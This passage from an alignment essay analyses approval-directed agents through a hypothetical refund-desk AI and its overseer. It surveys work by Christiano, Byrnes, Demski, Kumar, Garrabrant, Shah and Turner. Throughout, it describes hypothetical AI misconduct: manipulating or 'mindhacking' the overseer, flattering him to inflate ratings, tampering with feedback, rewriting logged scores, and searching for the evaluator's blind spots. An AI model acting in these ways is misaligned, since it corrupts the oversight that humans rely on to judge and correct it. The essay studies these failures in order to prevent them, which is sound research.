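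For example, Arthur might discover that Hugh's strict policy on late claims is driving away his best customers. Hugh may be irritated by the report at first, but glad Arthur sent it once he has read the evidence. Arthur would withhold the report if he were predicting Hugh's quick ratings, but might send it if he were predicting considered ones. The pessimist's dilemma is a good argument against rewarding Arthur for pleasing Hugh, but it applies less directly to Arthur's original rule, under which the present Hugh judges the plan to send the report.

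### Informing and manipulating

Hugh might endorse an action because Arthur gave him good information or because Arthur manipulated him. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that nobody has found a principled way to separate the two. Even a plain fact can change what someone wants, so Arthur can't avoid manipulation simply by leaving Hugh's wishes unchanged. Byrnes considers several proposals, including these:

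- **Penalize any change.** Max Harms suggested comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalizing the difference. Harms acknowledges that this would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy.
- **Compare with ideal reflection.** Information is good if it moves someone towards what he would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but doesn't know how to train an AI to want it.
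- **Don't aim at any conclusion.** The AI provides relevant information and has no preference about what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes likes this idea in some ways, but thinks it would make the AI bad at explaining things.

He objects to the last proposal because explaining something new and unintuitive takes effort. A good teacher notices where the student is confused and tries a different approach, which means caring about what the student ends up believing. If Arthur wants Hugh to understand the problem with the depot, Arthur may have to notice that Hugh has confused late parcels with broken ones and explain again.

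Arthur can avoid this kind of persuasion by following a rule to forward a weekly spreadsheet, but Hugh may then miss the problem. A predictor can help Arthur explain the problem, but it would also help him talk Hugh into something. This weakens Christiano's claim that honesty is easy to predict. Arthur can easily predict that Hugh would object to a lie, but it is much harder to say how forcefully Arthur should press a true point. Arthur could use Hugh's own judgment of where to draw the line, but Byrnes worries that an AI could gradually shift such judgments.

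### Ideas that Hugh doesn't understand

A predictor of Hugh also can't judge what Hugh can't judge. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* lists two major problems for approval-directed agents: how to trust the learned model of human evaluation, and how such agents can compete with systems that plan ahead.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes explains why putting the overseer's judgment inside the agent makes it harder for the agent to compete. An agent that tries to please a person outside it only needs that person to like the result, but if it uses a model of the person to evaluate its plans, the model has to judge ideas while the agent is still working on them. He imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and must decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The present overseer doesn't know what this means, so even a perfect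 prediction of his rating wouldn't help.

The refund desk could face a milder version of this problem. Suppose Arthur uses a statistical method that Hugh doesn't understand and concludes that a claim is almost certainly fraudulent. Hugh would therefore rate a refusal 0.3 and a refund 0.7. Arthur predicts both ratings correctly, so he issues the refund.

A table of Hugh's ratings would have the same limit. A proof assistant wouldn't, but it can't judge a refund.

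Arthur could try to explain the method first. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests rewarding an AI for explanations that a simulated person can understand. The commenter argues that the AI must have built its new concept from others, some of which are probably easier to grasp. In the discussion of his essay, Demski considers having an AI learn what a human would want it to do in each situation. He sees a big problem with this, because the AI would have to explain its possible states of mind in a way people could understand.

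### An overseer with AI assistants

Christiano's answer is to make the overseer more capable along with the agent. People start with a simple agent that they can judge themselves, then use AI assistants to help them judge the next one. His method for doing this is called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Hugh answers hard questions by giving parts of them to several copies of an AI assistant.
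2. Engineers train a new assistant to reproduce the answers of Hugh and his assistants, but much faster.
3. Hugh works with copies of the new assistant, and the process repeats.

In the fraud example, one copy could check how often the statistical method was right about old claims. Another could look for honest customers the method would have flagged as fraudulent, and a third could explain its main idea in plain language. With this help, Hugh might raise his rating of a refusal from 0.3 to 0.8. The predictor would then have to estimate what Hugh and his assistants would say together, which could differ a lot from what Hugh would say alone.

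A table that Hugh filled in alone wouldn't improve as he does. Someone would have to redo it after each round, and a log from before he had assistants would contain many verdicts he no longer accepts.

Mistakes might build up over the rounds, but in *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that a corrigible system would tend to correct them. An agent that knows Hugh's preferences only approximately can still know that he would want the approximation to improve, so it will help him improve it and will build successors that do the same. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes. Engineers would only need to get close enough to Hugh's values for the agent to accept correction. He admits that the argument is "not at all formal".

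Byrnes doubts both parts of this answer. He doesn't think the IDA algorithms would work very well, and he expects the resulting systems to be too weak to matter much for the risks from superintelligent AI. Part of his reasoning is in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), where he argues that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating people. If engineers made a language model keep learning by repeatedly collecting data and updating its weights, he would attribute the learning to that training process, not to the imitation. If he's right, a thousand assistants that imitate what people can already do might not learn an unfamiliar field well enough to explain it to Hugh. In his dialogue, the pessimist dismisses the basin of attraction as "wishful thinking".

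The commenter on Byrnes's essay replies that GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, had probably solved an open problem from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, so arguments against IDA may also rule out things that language models can already do. This is reasonable evidence that language models can go beyond what people have already worked out. But people can check a mathematical solution without trusting the system that produced it. For ideas that people can't check this way, it is much less clear that assistants could make Hugh a good judge.

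### Where little is lost

A predictor improves Arthur's decisions about asking only if some requests are worth asking about and others aren't. Otherwise, a single fixed rule does as well as a perfect predictor. Suppose asking lowers Arthur's score by 0.1. If Arthur's usual action is right at least 95% of the time for every kind of request, Arthur should never ask. If it is right only 60% of the time for every kind, Arthur should always ask, provided Hugh has time to answer.

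A predictor also adds little when the exceptions are rare. If rules that Hugh trusts settle 99.5% of the 10,000 daily requests, he can handle the other 50 in just over four hours. A predictor could save him some of those hours, but a poor one could easily take up more of his time than it saved, as Heath's experiment with learned approval suggests.

Little is lost in the desk's routine checks and payments, or in proofs and well-tested programs, where a fixed oracle can do the judging.

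Arthur would lose much more without a predictor if it also had to write replies to angry customers, decide which problems to report or notice when a seemingly ordinary request is unusual. Engineers could therefore use fixed rules for routine payments and either Hugh or a predictor for everything else.

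## Is an agent safer without a model of its overseer?

Arthur is less useful without a predictor, so removing it makes sense only if we expect Arthur to be safer as a result. Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that it would be. One of their examples of a human model is a network that accurately predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome, which is close to what Arthur's predictor does. They give four reasons to be wary of such models, but don't consider these reasons decisive.

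### Checking work that was made to please the checker

Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city. Engineers test it on invented data first, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think the engineers should be more reassured if the system has no model of people. A design that looks good probably is good if the system only models transport, but a system that also models what people find convincing may have produced a design that merely looks good.

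Suppose 60% of the designs are good and reviewers like 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, they might like 20% of the bad designs too, so

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{liked}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.87$$

If the system can make bad designs look as good as the others, reviewers like 90% of the bad ones too, and the probability falls back to 60%, where it was before the review. Kumar and Garrabrant call this the loss of an independent audit.

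At the refund desk, Hugh audits Arthur by reviewing its decisions. If Arthur chose them by predicting what Hugh would approve of, Hugh's approval is weak evidence that they were right. Having Arthur use a table or log of ratings instead doesn't make the audit independent, because Hugh supplied those ratings too. If he trusts customers who write politely too much, he will enter generous ratings for them in the table and approve the same refunds when he reviews them. To catch this, the shop needs a different auditor or a different source of ratings. A proof assistant is independent in this sense, because how persuasive a proof sounds doesn't affect whether it passes.

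The two still differ in degree. A table repeats the mistakes Hugh made when he filled it in, whereas a predictor lets Arthur look for new messages that exploit the same weakness.

Some of the problem remains when a system has no model of humans. When reviewers find a flaw, engineers fix the system and try again, which gradually favours versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about this selection because it happens once per version, while a system that models its reviewers can optimize for their approval in every decision.

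One reader of their essay suggested a partial test in which a system is trained on deliberately distorted approval and audited with better judgments. At the refund desk, Arthur could learn from Hugh's ten-second ratings, and Hugh could audit Arthur with five-minute ones. Good results would show that Arthur tolerates some error in the ratings, though perhaps not the errors Hugh still makes after five minutes.

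### When the code has a bug

Kumar and Garrabrant's second reason is that an ordinary programming mistake can change how a system uses its knowledge, and the worst outcomes require knowledge of what people want. Their toy example is an objective with the wrong sign.

When OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings, a code change accidentally reversed both the reward and the penalty meant to keep the text natural. Because both were reversed, the model wrote fluent English that people would rate poorly. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

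A fixed oracle with the wrong sign would also make Arthur choose badly. For the broken lamp at 60% confidence, Arthur would refuse the refund instead of asking Hugh. The damage depends on the information in the oracle and how many options Arthur has. If Arthur writes its own replies, a reversed predictor would lead it to send the messages Hugh would find most appalling, whereas a reversed program that checks the amount would just make it send the wrong amount. A reversed log would make Arthur repeat decisions that Hugh disapproved of, but the shop has already survived those decisions.

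Bugs could also lead to manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system with an accurate model of people is already close to one that manipulates them, so a small mistake might be enough. Replacing the predictor reduces this danger only if the rest of the system knows little about people, which is unlikely if Arthur began as a language model.

They also worry that if an AI accurately encodes what its owners value, someone can threaten those values to get what they want from it. A customer might threaten to post 100 false reviews unless Arthur pays. If Hugh would give in, Arthur will too when using a good predictor of Hugh or a table in which Hugh has entered that choice. Arthur would ignore the threat when following a rulebook that doesn't mention reviews. A stolen predictor would be even more useful to a fraudster, who could test thousands of messages on it before sending the best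 one, while a stolen rulebook would reveal only the rules.

People disagree about whether human models make the worst outcomes more likely overall. In the discussion of the essay, one commenter argued that an AI maximizing something like happiness could go wrong in ways that resemble torture, while one maximizing paperclips would more likely just kill everyone. Another answered that the paperclip maximizer's values wouldn't stop it from making threats, and that a system with nearly the right values might still have some compassion.

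### People inside the model

The other two reasons depend on how detailed the model is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of morally relevant beings inside a computation. If a system models a person in enough detail, the model might matter morally for the same reasons the person does.

A system that predicts people may also come to contain something that pursues goals of its own, because people pursue goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano mentions a related possibility, that the simplest explanation of Hugh's past ratings might be a program that imitates them to influence Arthur later.

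Fixed tables, rulebooks and replayed logs remove these two dangers more clearly than the others, because they store Hugh's verdicts without recreating his thinking. But a modest predictor probably avoids them too, since a small network that maps 20 facts about a refund to a rating has little in common with a person. The dangers are greater if Arthur has to predict what Hugh would conclude after days of reflection.

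### Useful systems need to know what people want

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, accepts much of this reasoning but thinks AI systems will contain models of humans anyway and that researchers should work out how to deal with them. He argues that an AI could behave in a vast number of ways, and that each bit of information about what people want rules out half of them. A very useful system needs many bits, and a system that has them understands people well enough to model them, at least implicitly.

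The refund table has four possible actions for each of 1,048,576 kinds of request, so picking out one policy takes two bits per kind, or about 2.1 million bits. A 2,000-character page of rules is only 16,000 bits. The page can still describe a good policy if what Hugh wants is simple, but it can't contain many exceptions.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede part of this. They note that a transit network is for people, so the task of designing one is hard even to specify without modelling them, and that puzzles contain some information about their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant also say they don't know how people would use a system that only proves theorems to bring about a better future.

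Shah also objects that developers who avoid human models would give up performance, so research on avoiding them matters mainly if developers coordinate or if one gets so far ahead that it can accept the loss. He considers the second case particularly unlikely.

### Oversight teaches an AI about its overseer

In a later conversation with Garrabrant, Shah began by arguing that an AI's task mostly determines how much it learns about people, whatever the source of its feedback. For example, a system that does physics needs to learn little about people even if they train it, while a system that sells things needs to learn a lot.

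Garrabrant pointed out that many safety methods have people judge how an AI reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Their judgments reflect how people think, so the AI learns about people even if its task is physics. Shah hadn't appreciated this before and provisionally agreed. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, but would add only about 1% to that in a marketing system.

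Hugh's ratings are feedback of this kind, because he judges Arthur's actions without seeing the results. This hardly matters at the refund desk, where Arthur would learn about people even without a predictor of Hugh, because it deals with customers who complain, plead and sometimes lie. If Arthur proved theorems, Hugh's ratings of each step might be Arthur's main source of information about people, and replacing Hugh with a proof assistant could make a real difference.

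By then, Garrabrant had a different main reason for avoiding human models. He thought people might learn to check whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether an AI that thinks about people is trying to help them or manipulate them, so a ban on all thinking about people would be easier to enforce.

A ban would have its own risk, because an AI that gets no human feedback on its reasoning has to discover how to reason for itself and may do so in ways that people can't follow. Shah also doubted that an AI's ignorance of people would remain a safeguard. A physics system somewhat smarter than people might be safer without human models, but a far more intelligent one could quickly learn about people if it sought more resources. Both men thought a plan without human models was unlikely to work. Garrabrant still wanted more research on it because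 it was neglected and its risks were different in kind, while Shah preferred to improve oversight.

### Present and future approval

The predictor, which has been the hazard so far, can also protect Hugh. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski starts with agents that predict their reward and try to maximize it. Such an agent has a reason to seize control of whatever supplies the reward, which researchers call "wireheading". One remedy is to have the agent judge each plan with its current evaluator. Rewriting the evaluator to give higher scores then looks like a bad plan, because the current evaluator gives no credit for high scores.

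That remedy is incomplete when the score depends on what a human likes, because the agent can manipulate the human. Demski calls this the "hard problem" of wireheading. Approval-direction applies the same remedy to the human, so the choice is between these two rules:

$$a_{\text{future}} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\text{rating Hugh enters after } a]$$

$$a_{\text{present}} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\text{rating Hugh would give } a \text{ now}]$$

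Christiano separates the two with an example. Suppose Arthur can attach a flattering note to its report on a decision. The note raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but he always rates a report 0.1 higher if it has no note.

| Arthur's action | Rating from Hugh before he reads a note | Rating from Hugh after he reads one |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the note | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Leave it off | 0.7 | 0.9 |

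An agent that wants future approval expects approval of 0.8 with the note and 0.7 without it, so it attaches the note. An agent following Arthur's rule compares the two actions within one column and leaves the note off, whichever column it uses.

The same rule applies to more drastic plans. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considers an AI that could take its user's brain apart to learn exactly what the user wants. The AI can easily predict that the user would object now, even if the procedure would answer every remaining question about his preferences.

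*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes a person who takes pride in being honest and judges plans in the same way. He would love the approval of a friend he admires, but thinking about what the friend would say now puts him off getting it by deceit. Byrnes concedes that other motives might still outweigh this.

A commenter asks what would correct such a person if the approval he imagines drifted away from what is good. A cartoon character he admires can't object, but Hugh can object to Arthur's decisions as long as he keeps reviewing a random sample of them.

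Present approval protects Hugh in two ways. Arthur's action doesn't change the rating it is judged by, and the rating is low for plans that Hugh would recognize as manipulative. A fixed oracle provides the first protection automatically, but often not the second.

| What Arthur uses | Can its action change the rating? | Does a new manipulative plan score low? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted future approval | Yes | Only if Hugh would see through it |
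| Predicted present approval | No | Yes, if the predictor recognizes it |
| Table or rulebook | No | Only if an entry covers it |
| Replayed log | No | Arthur doesn't consider new plans |

For example, suppose a rulebook requires only that a refusal give the correct reason. A reply that also frightens the customer out of complaining again would get a perfect score. A model that predicts Hugh's approval would probably give it a lower score, even if nobody had thought to forbid such replies.

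### Could Arthur still persuade Hugh?

In Christiano's 2014 version, Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters later, which blurs the line between present and future approval. One commenter asked whether Arthur would show Hugh an argument that would "mindhack" him, giving him alien values and making him approve of whatever Arthur did.

Christiano's reply compares two actions, doing nothing and hacking Hugh, as rated by Hugh in his normal state and after a hack. With invented numbers:

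| | Do nothing | Hack Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from the normal Hugh | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rating from the hacked Hugh | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An agent that wants the highest score compares 0.9 from the normal Hugh with 1.0 from the hacked one, so it hacks him. Arthur first estimates the probability *p* that Hugh will have been hacked when he enters the ratings, then uses that probability for both actions:

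$$\text{do nothing: } 0.9 - 0.8p \qquad \text{hack: } 0.1 + 0.9p$$

Hacking looks better only if *p* is above 47%. But *p* is partly a prediction of Arthur's own behavior. If Arthur expects to leave Hugh alone, it does, but expecting to hack him can also be self-fulfilling. Christiano admits it is hard to know which would happen.

He relies more on two other safeguards. The first is to keep each action too small to contain a whole attack, which also answers the commenter's worry that a single "action" might cut off Hugh's terminal and then spend as long as necessary taking it over. The second is to define a rating as what Hugh would say if the action *hadn't* happened. Hugh's ratings then come only from the top row, where doing nothing scores higher, 0.9 to 0.1.

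### Training on real scores

A system without an explicit predictor can lose this protection. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL* (2020) considers agents that learn from approval and optimize only the feedback on their current step. Standard reinforcement learning still gives them an incentive to tamper with that feedback, because training reinforces whatever gets a high score.

In the example of the flattering note, a policy trained on Hugh's scores gets 0.8 when it attaches the note and 0.7 when it doesn't, so it learns to attach the note without ever having to predict that flattery works.

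The proposed solution is "decoupled approval", which keeps the action that training is evaluating independent of anything that corrupts the feedback. For example, Arthur could take one action while Hugh rates another that the policy has drawn independently. If Arthur attaches notes a fraction *q* of the time, the average ratings are

$$\text{note: } 0.6 + 0.2q \qquad \text{no note: } 0.7 + 0.2q$$

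The flattery now benefits both options equally, so training favours leaving the note off. But this simple version only partly solves the hacking example. There, *q* replaces *p*, so training discourages hacking only while the policy hacks less than 47% of the time.

### Ratings distorted by looking

Somebody also has to look at an action to rate it, and Christiano has warned that looking at it can distort the person's judgment. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he says the agent has an incentive to cause this distortion only when it shows people its actions, not when it carries them out, but he admits that some researchers consider the problem a "deal-breaker".

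One commenter on his 2014 essay described a perfect simulation of Hugh that reads a description of every possible sequence of actions and turns a dial to show how much it approves. An exhaustive search would find a description that brainwashes the simulation into turning the dial all the way up. Perfect prediction makes this problem worse, because the simulation is vulnerable to everything that Hugh is.

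A reply in that discussion pointed out that such a plan needn't do any harm when the agent carries it out, since the description does the brainwashing. It also recommended searching over single actions and making Hugh smarter than whatever generates them. These steps would help, but according to the same reply, a long enough search will still find actions that Hugh misjudges, even if the generator is dumb.

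A lookup table for the four refund actions avoids the problem almost completely, because Hugh reads only "refund", "refuse", "offer credit" and "ask", which are too short to contain an argument that could brainwash him. But if Arthur writes a paragraph to explain each decision, that paragraph could contain such an argument.

### Does a poor predictor fail harmlessly?

The predictor's mistakes may not be dangerous. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, defended this view in an exchange with Wei Dai, though he said he held it lightly. He argued that an agent needs a very particular kind of policy to seek power or work against people. In his view, maximizing a reward signal reliably produces such policies, but errors in a predictor of approval would almost never produce one by chance. A worse predictor would therefore make the agent less useful but not hostile.

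Dai was less sure. An approval-directed agent has to learn what it means for Hugh to consider something at length, and it needs an accurate model of the present Hugh as a starting point. It could get either wrong, so it wasn't obvious to Dai that the design was much more robust than the alternative under discussion, in which an AI infers a person's preferences from behaviour. He still leaned towards Christiano's approach, partly because he understood it better.

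Turner's argument is convincing when errors are random and Arthur has few options. If someone scrambled the ratings of the four refund actions, Arthur would pay the wrong customers, and Hugh would soon notice.

Christiano describes a less innocent error, in which the predictor models the wrong overseer. If that overseer were rational, they would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, so that Hugh wouldn't discover the mistake and fix it. Christiano thinks a failed attempt to specify Hugh is unlikely to specify another intelligent person by accident. This could happen more easily at the refund desk if a dishonest employee often used Hugh's account to rate actions. A predictor trained on those ratings might lead the agent to pay the employee's friends inconspicuously.

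Search also makes errors less random. Suppose one draft reply in 10,000 is manipulative and the predictor gives every such draft the top score. If Arthur writes one draft per customer, it sends about one manipulative reply a day. If it writes 5,000 drafts and sends the one with the highest score, then

$$1 - 0.9999^{5{,}000} \approx 39\%$$

of its replies are manipulative, or about 3,900 a day. The predictor is no worse than before.

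### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

Turner later made a broader version of this objection himself. He compares an AI that values diamonds with one that values a high score from a diamond evaluator. Only the second AI would get what it values by fooling the evaluator, and training would have rewarded it for thinking of ways to raise the score. He would expect it to make plans such as studying how the evaluator works. Turner puts approval-directed agents in the second group, with predicted approval in place of the diamond score.

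Shah doesn't accept the distinction, because both AIs choose plans using some model of the world or of value, and a plan can exploit errors in either kind of model. In his view, the outcome depends on whether the evaluator detects plans that would exploit its errors. An evaluator that could reason about such a plan and give it a low rating might work fine. He also says that to show that one design is safer, Turner has to explain how training would produce the diamond-valuing AI.

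Shah's reply works best for a simple agent that picks the highest-rated action from a short list, since it hasn't learned any tricks for raising the rating. Turner's criticism applies more strongly if engineers train Arthur for months to write messages that a predictor rates highly, because this training strengthens whatever habits exploit the predictor.

The criticism applies equally to a fixed oracle, since it doesn't depend on the evaluator being a model of a human. An agent can search for loopholes in a rulebook or gaps in a test suite, and in the experiments with frozen reward models, agents did something similar. A complete table of considered ratings is an exception because Arthur can exploit only Hugh's own mistakes.

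The exploits differ in how easily people can spot them. A program that passes three tests by storing the answers looks absurd to anyone who reads it, but a message that fools an accurate model of Hugh may also fool Hugh when he reviews the decision. Kumar and Garrabrant's point about independent audits applies here too, and it favours a crude oracle over an excellent predictor.

### Approval for approved reasons

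In a 2014 essay, Christiano suggests a way to keep Arthur from looking for Hugh's mistakes. Even if Arthur's outward actions are approval-directed, its predictor might work like a goal-directed agent, doing whatever calculations lead to a good prediction. Christiano would make those internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur would do a calculation because Hugh would approve of it.

For example, while drafting a refusal, Arthur might consider listing phrases that would distract Hugh from the missing evidence. Hugh would give that step a low rating, so Arthur wouldn't list the phrases or write the misleading draft. Christiano calls the aim "approval for approved reasons". An internally approval-directed agent wouldn't try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh wouldn't approve of trying.

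*Abstract approval-direction* describes two ways to organize such a system. Engineers could choose every internal step for its effect on the rating of the final action, or give each step its own rating. Christiano prefers separate ratings where they are practical, but he doesn't think the first arrangement is obviously dangerous.

An agent can't choose every step by whether Hugh would approve. Working out whether he would approve already requires a computer to copy numbers from one place to another, so the lowest-level steps have to follow fixed instructions. Christiano accepts this and notes that the same is true of goal-directed agents. In both cases, designers choose simple routines that they expect to produce the behaviour they want when combined.

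One commenter objected that internal approval-direction only moves Hugh's errors down a level. That seems partly right. Hugh might find a small step easier to judge than a finished plan, but he could approve many harmless-looking steps that add up to something he would reject. Christiano also considers this part of the design uncertain, and his largest concern was whether approval-directed parts would reliably produce an approval-directed whole.

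Current training methods make it even harder, because they adjust a whole network according to its output and give engineers little control over the steps inside. Christiano at first thought that such training probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. He later changed his mind and made it a priority to find out how to do it.

Neither substitute for the predictor fits this proposal well. A table would need an entry for every kind of thought, and the refund log contains decisions without the reasoning behind them. Internal approval-direction also gives Arthur much more information about how Hugh thinks. So Christiano's main protection against an agent exploiting its overseer requires more of the human modelling that Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid.

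### What an old log protects against

If Hugh finished the log before Arthur started work, the bottom row of the hacking table no longer applies. Arthur can't change the ratings already in the log, and a hacked Hugh won't add new ones. An agent that replays the log therefore has no reason to flatter Hugh, and its expectation of hacking him can't become self-fulfilling.

But the log preserves any manipulation that happened while Hugh was filling it in. Suppose an earlier version of Arthur attached flattering notes to some of its reports. Hugh rated those reports 0.8 and the others 0.7, so the log seems to show that he likes the notes. An agent trained on it will flatter him too, even though he can no longer reward it. To prevent this, Hugh could rate each decision before he sees the note, or rate old decisions by staff who had no reason to influence him.

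Another problem appears if engineers train a predictor on the log, because it might learn to estimate the rating recorded in the file instead of Hugh's opinion. It would then give a high rating to a plan that changes every entry in the file to 1. Demski's bridge-building system has the same problem. It might learn from its labelled examples what a bridge is, or it might learn the category "whatever people labelled as a bridge", which always fits the examples at least as well.

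More examples of the usual kind don't help, because the recorded rating is always the label. Demski suggests having people judge invented cases in which nobody is labelling, so that the two interpretations give different answers. For example, Hugh could rate a refund in an imaginary shop that has no approval log. To choose such cases well, Hugh would need to know which wrong interpretations are among the predictor's hypotheses, and Demski says explaining a learned model to people is a large problem in itself.
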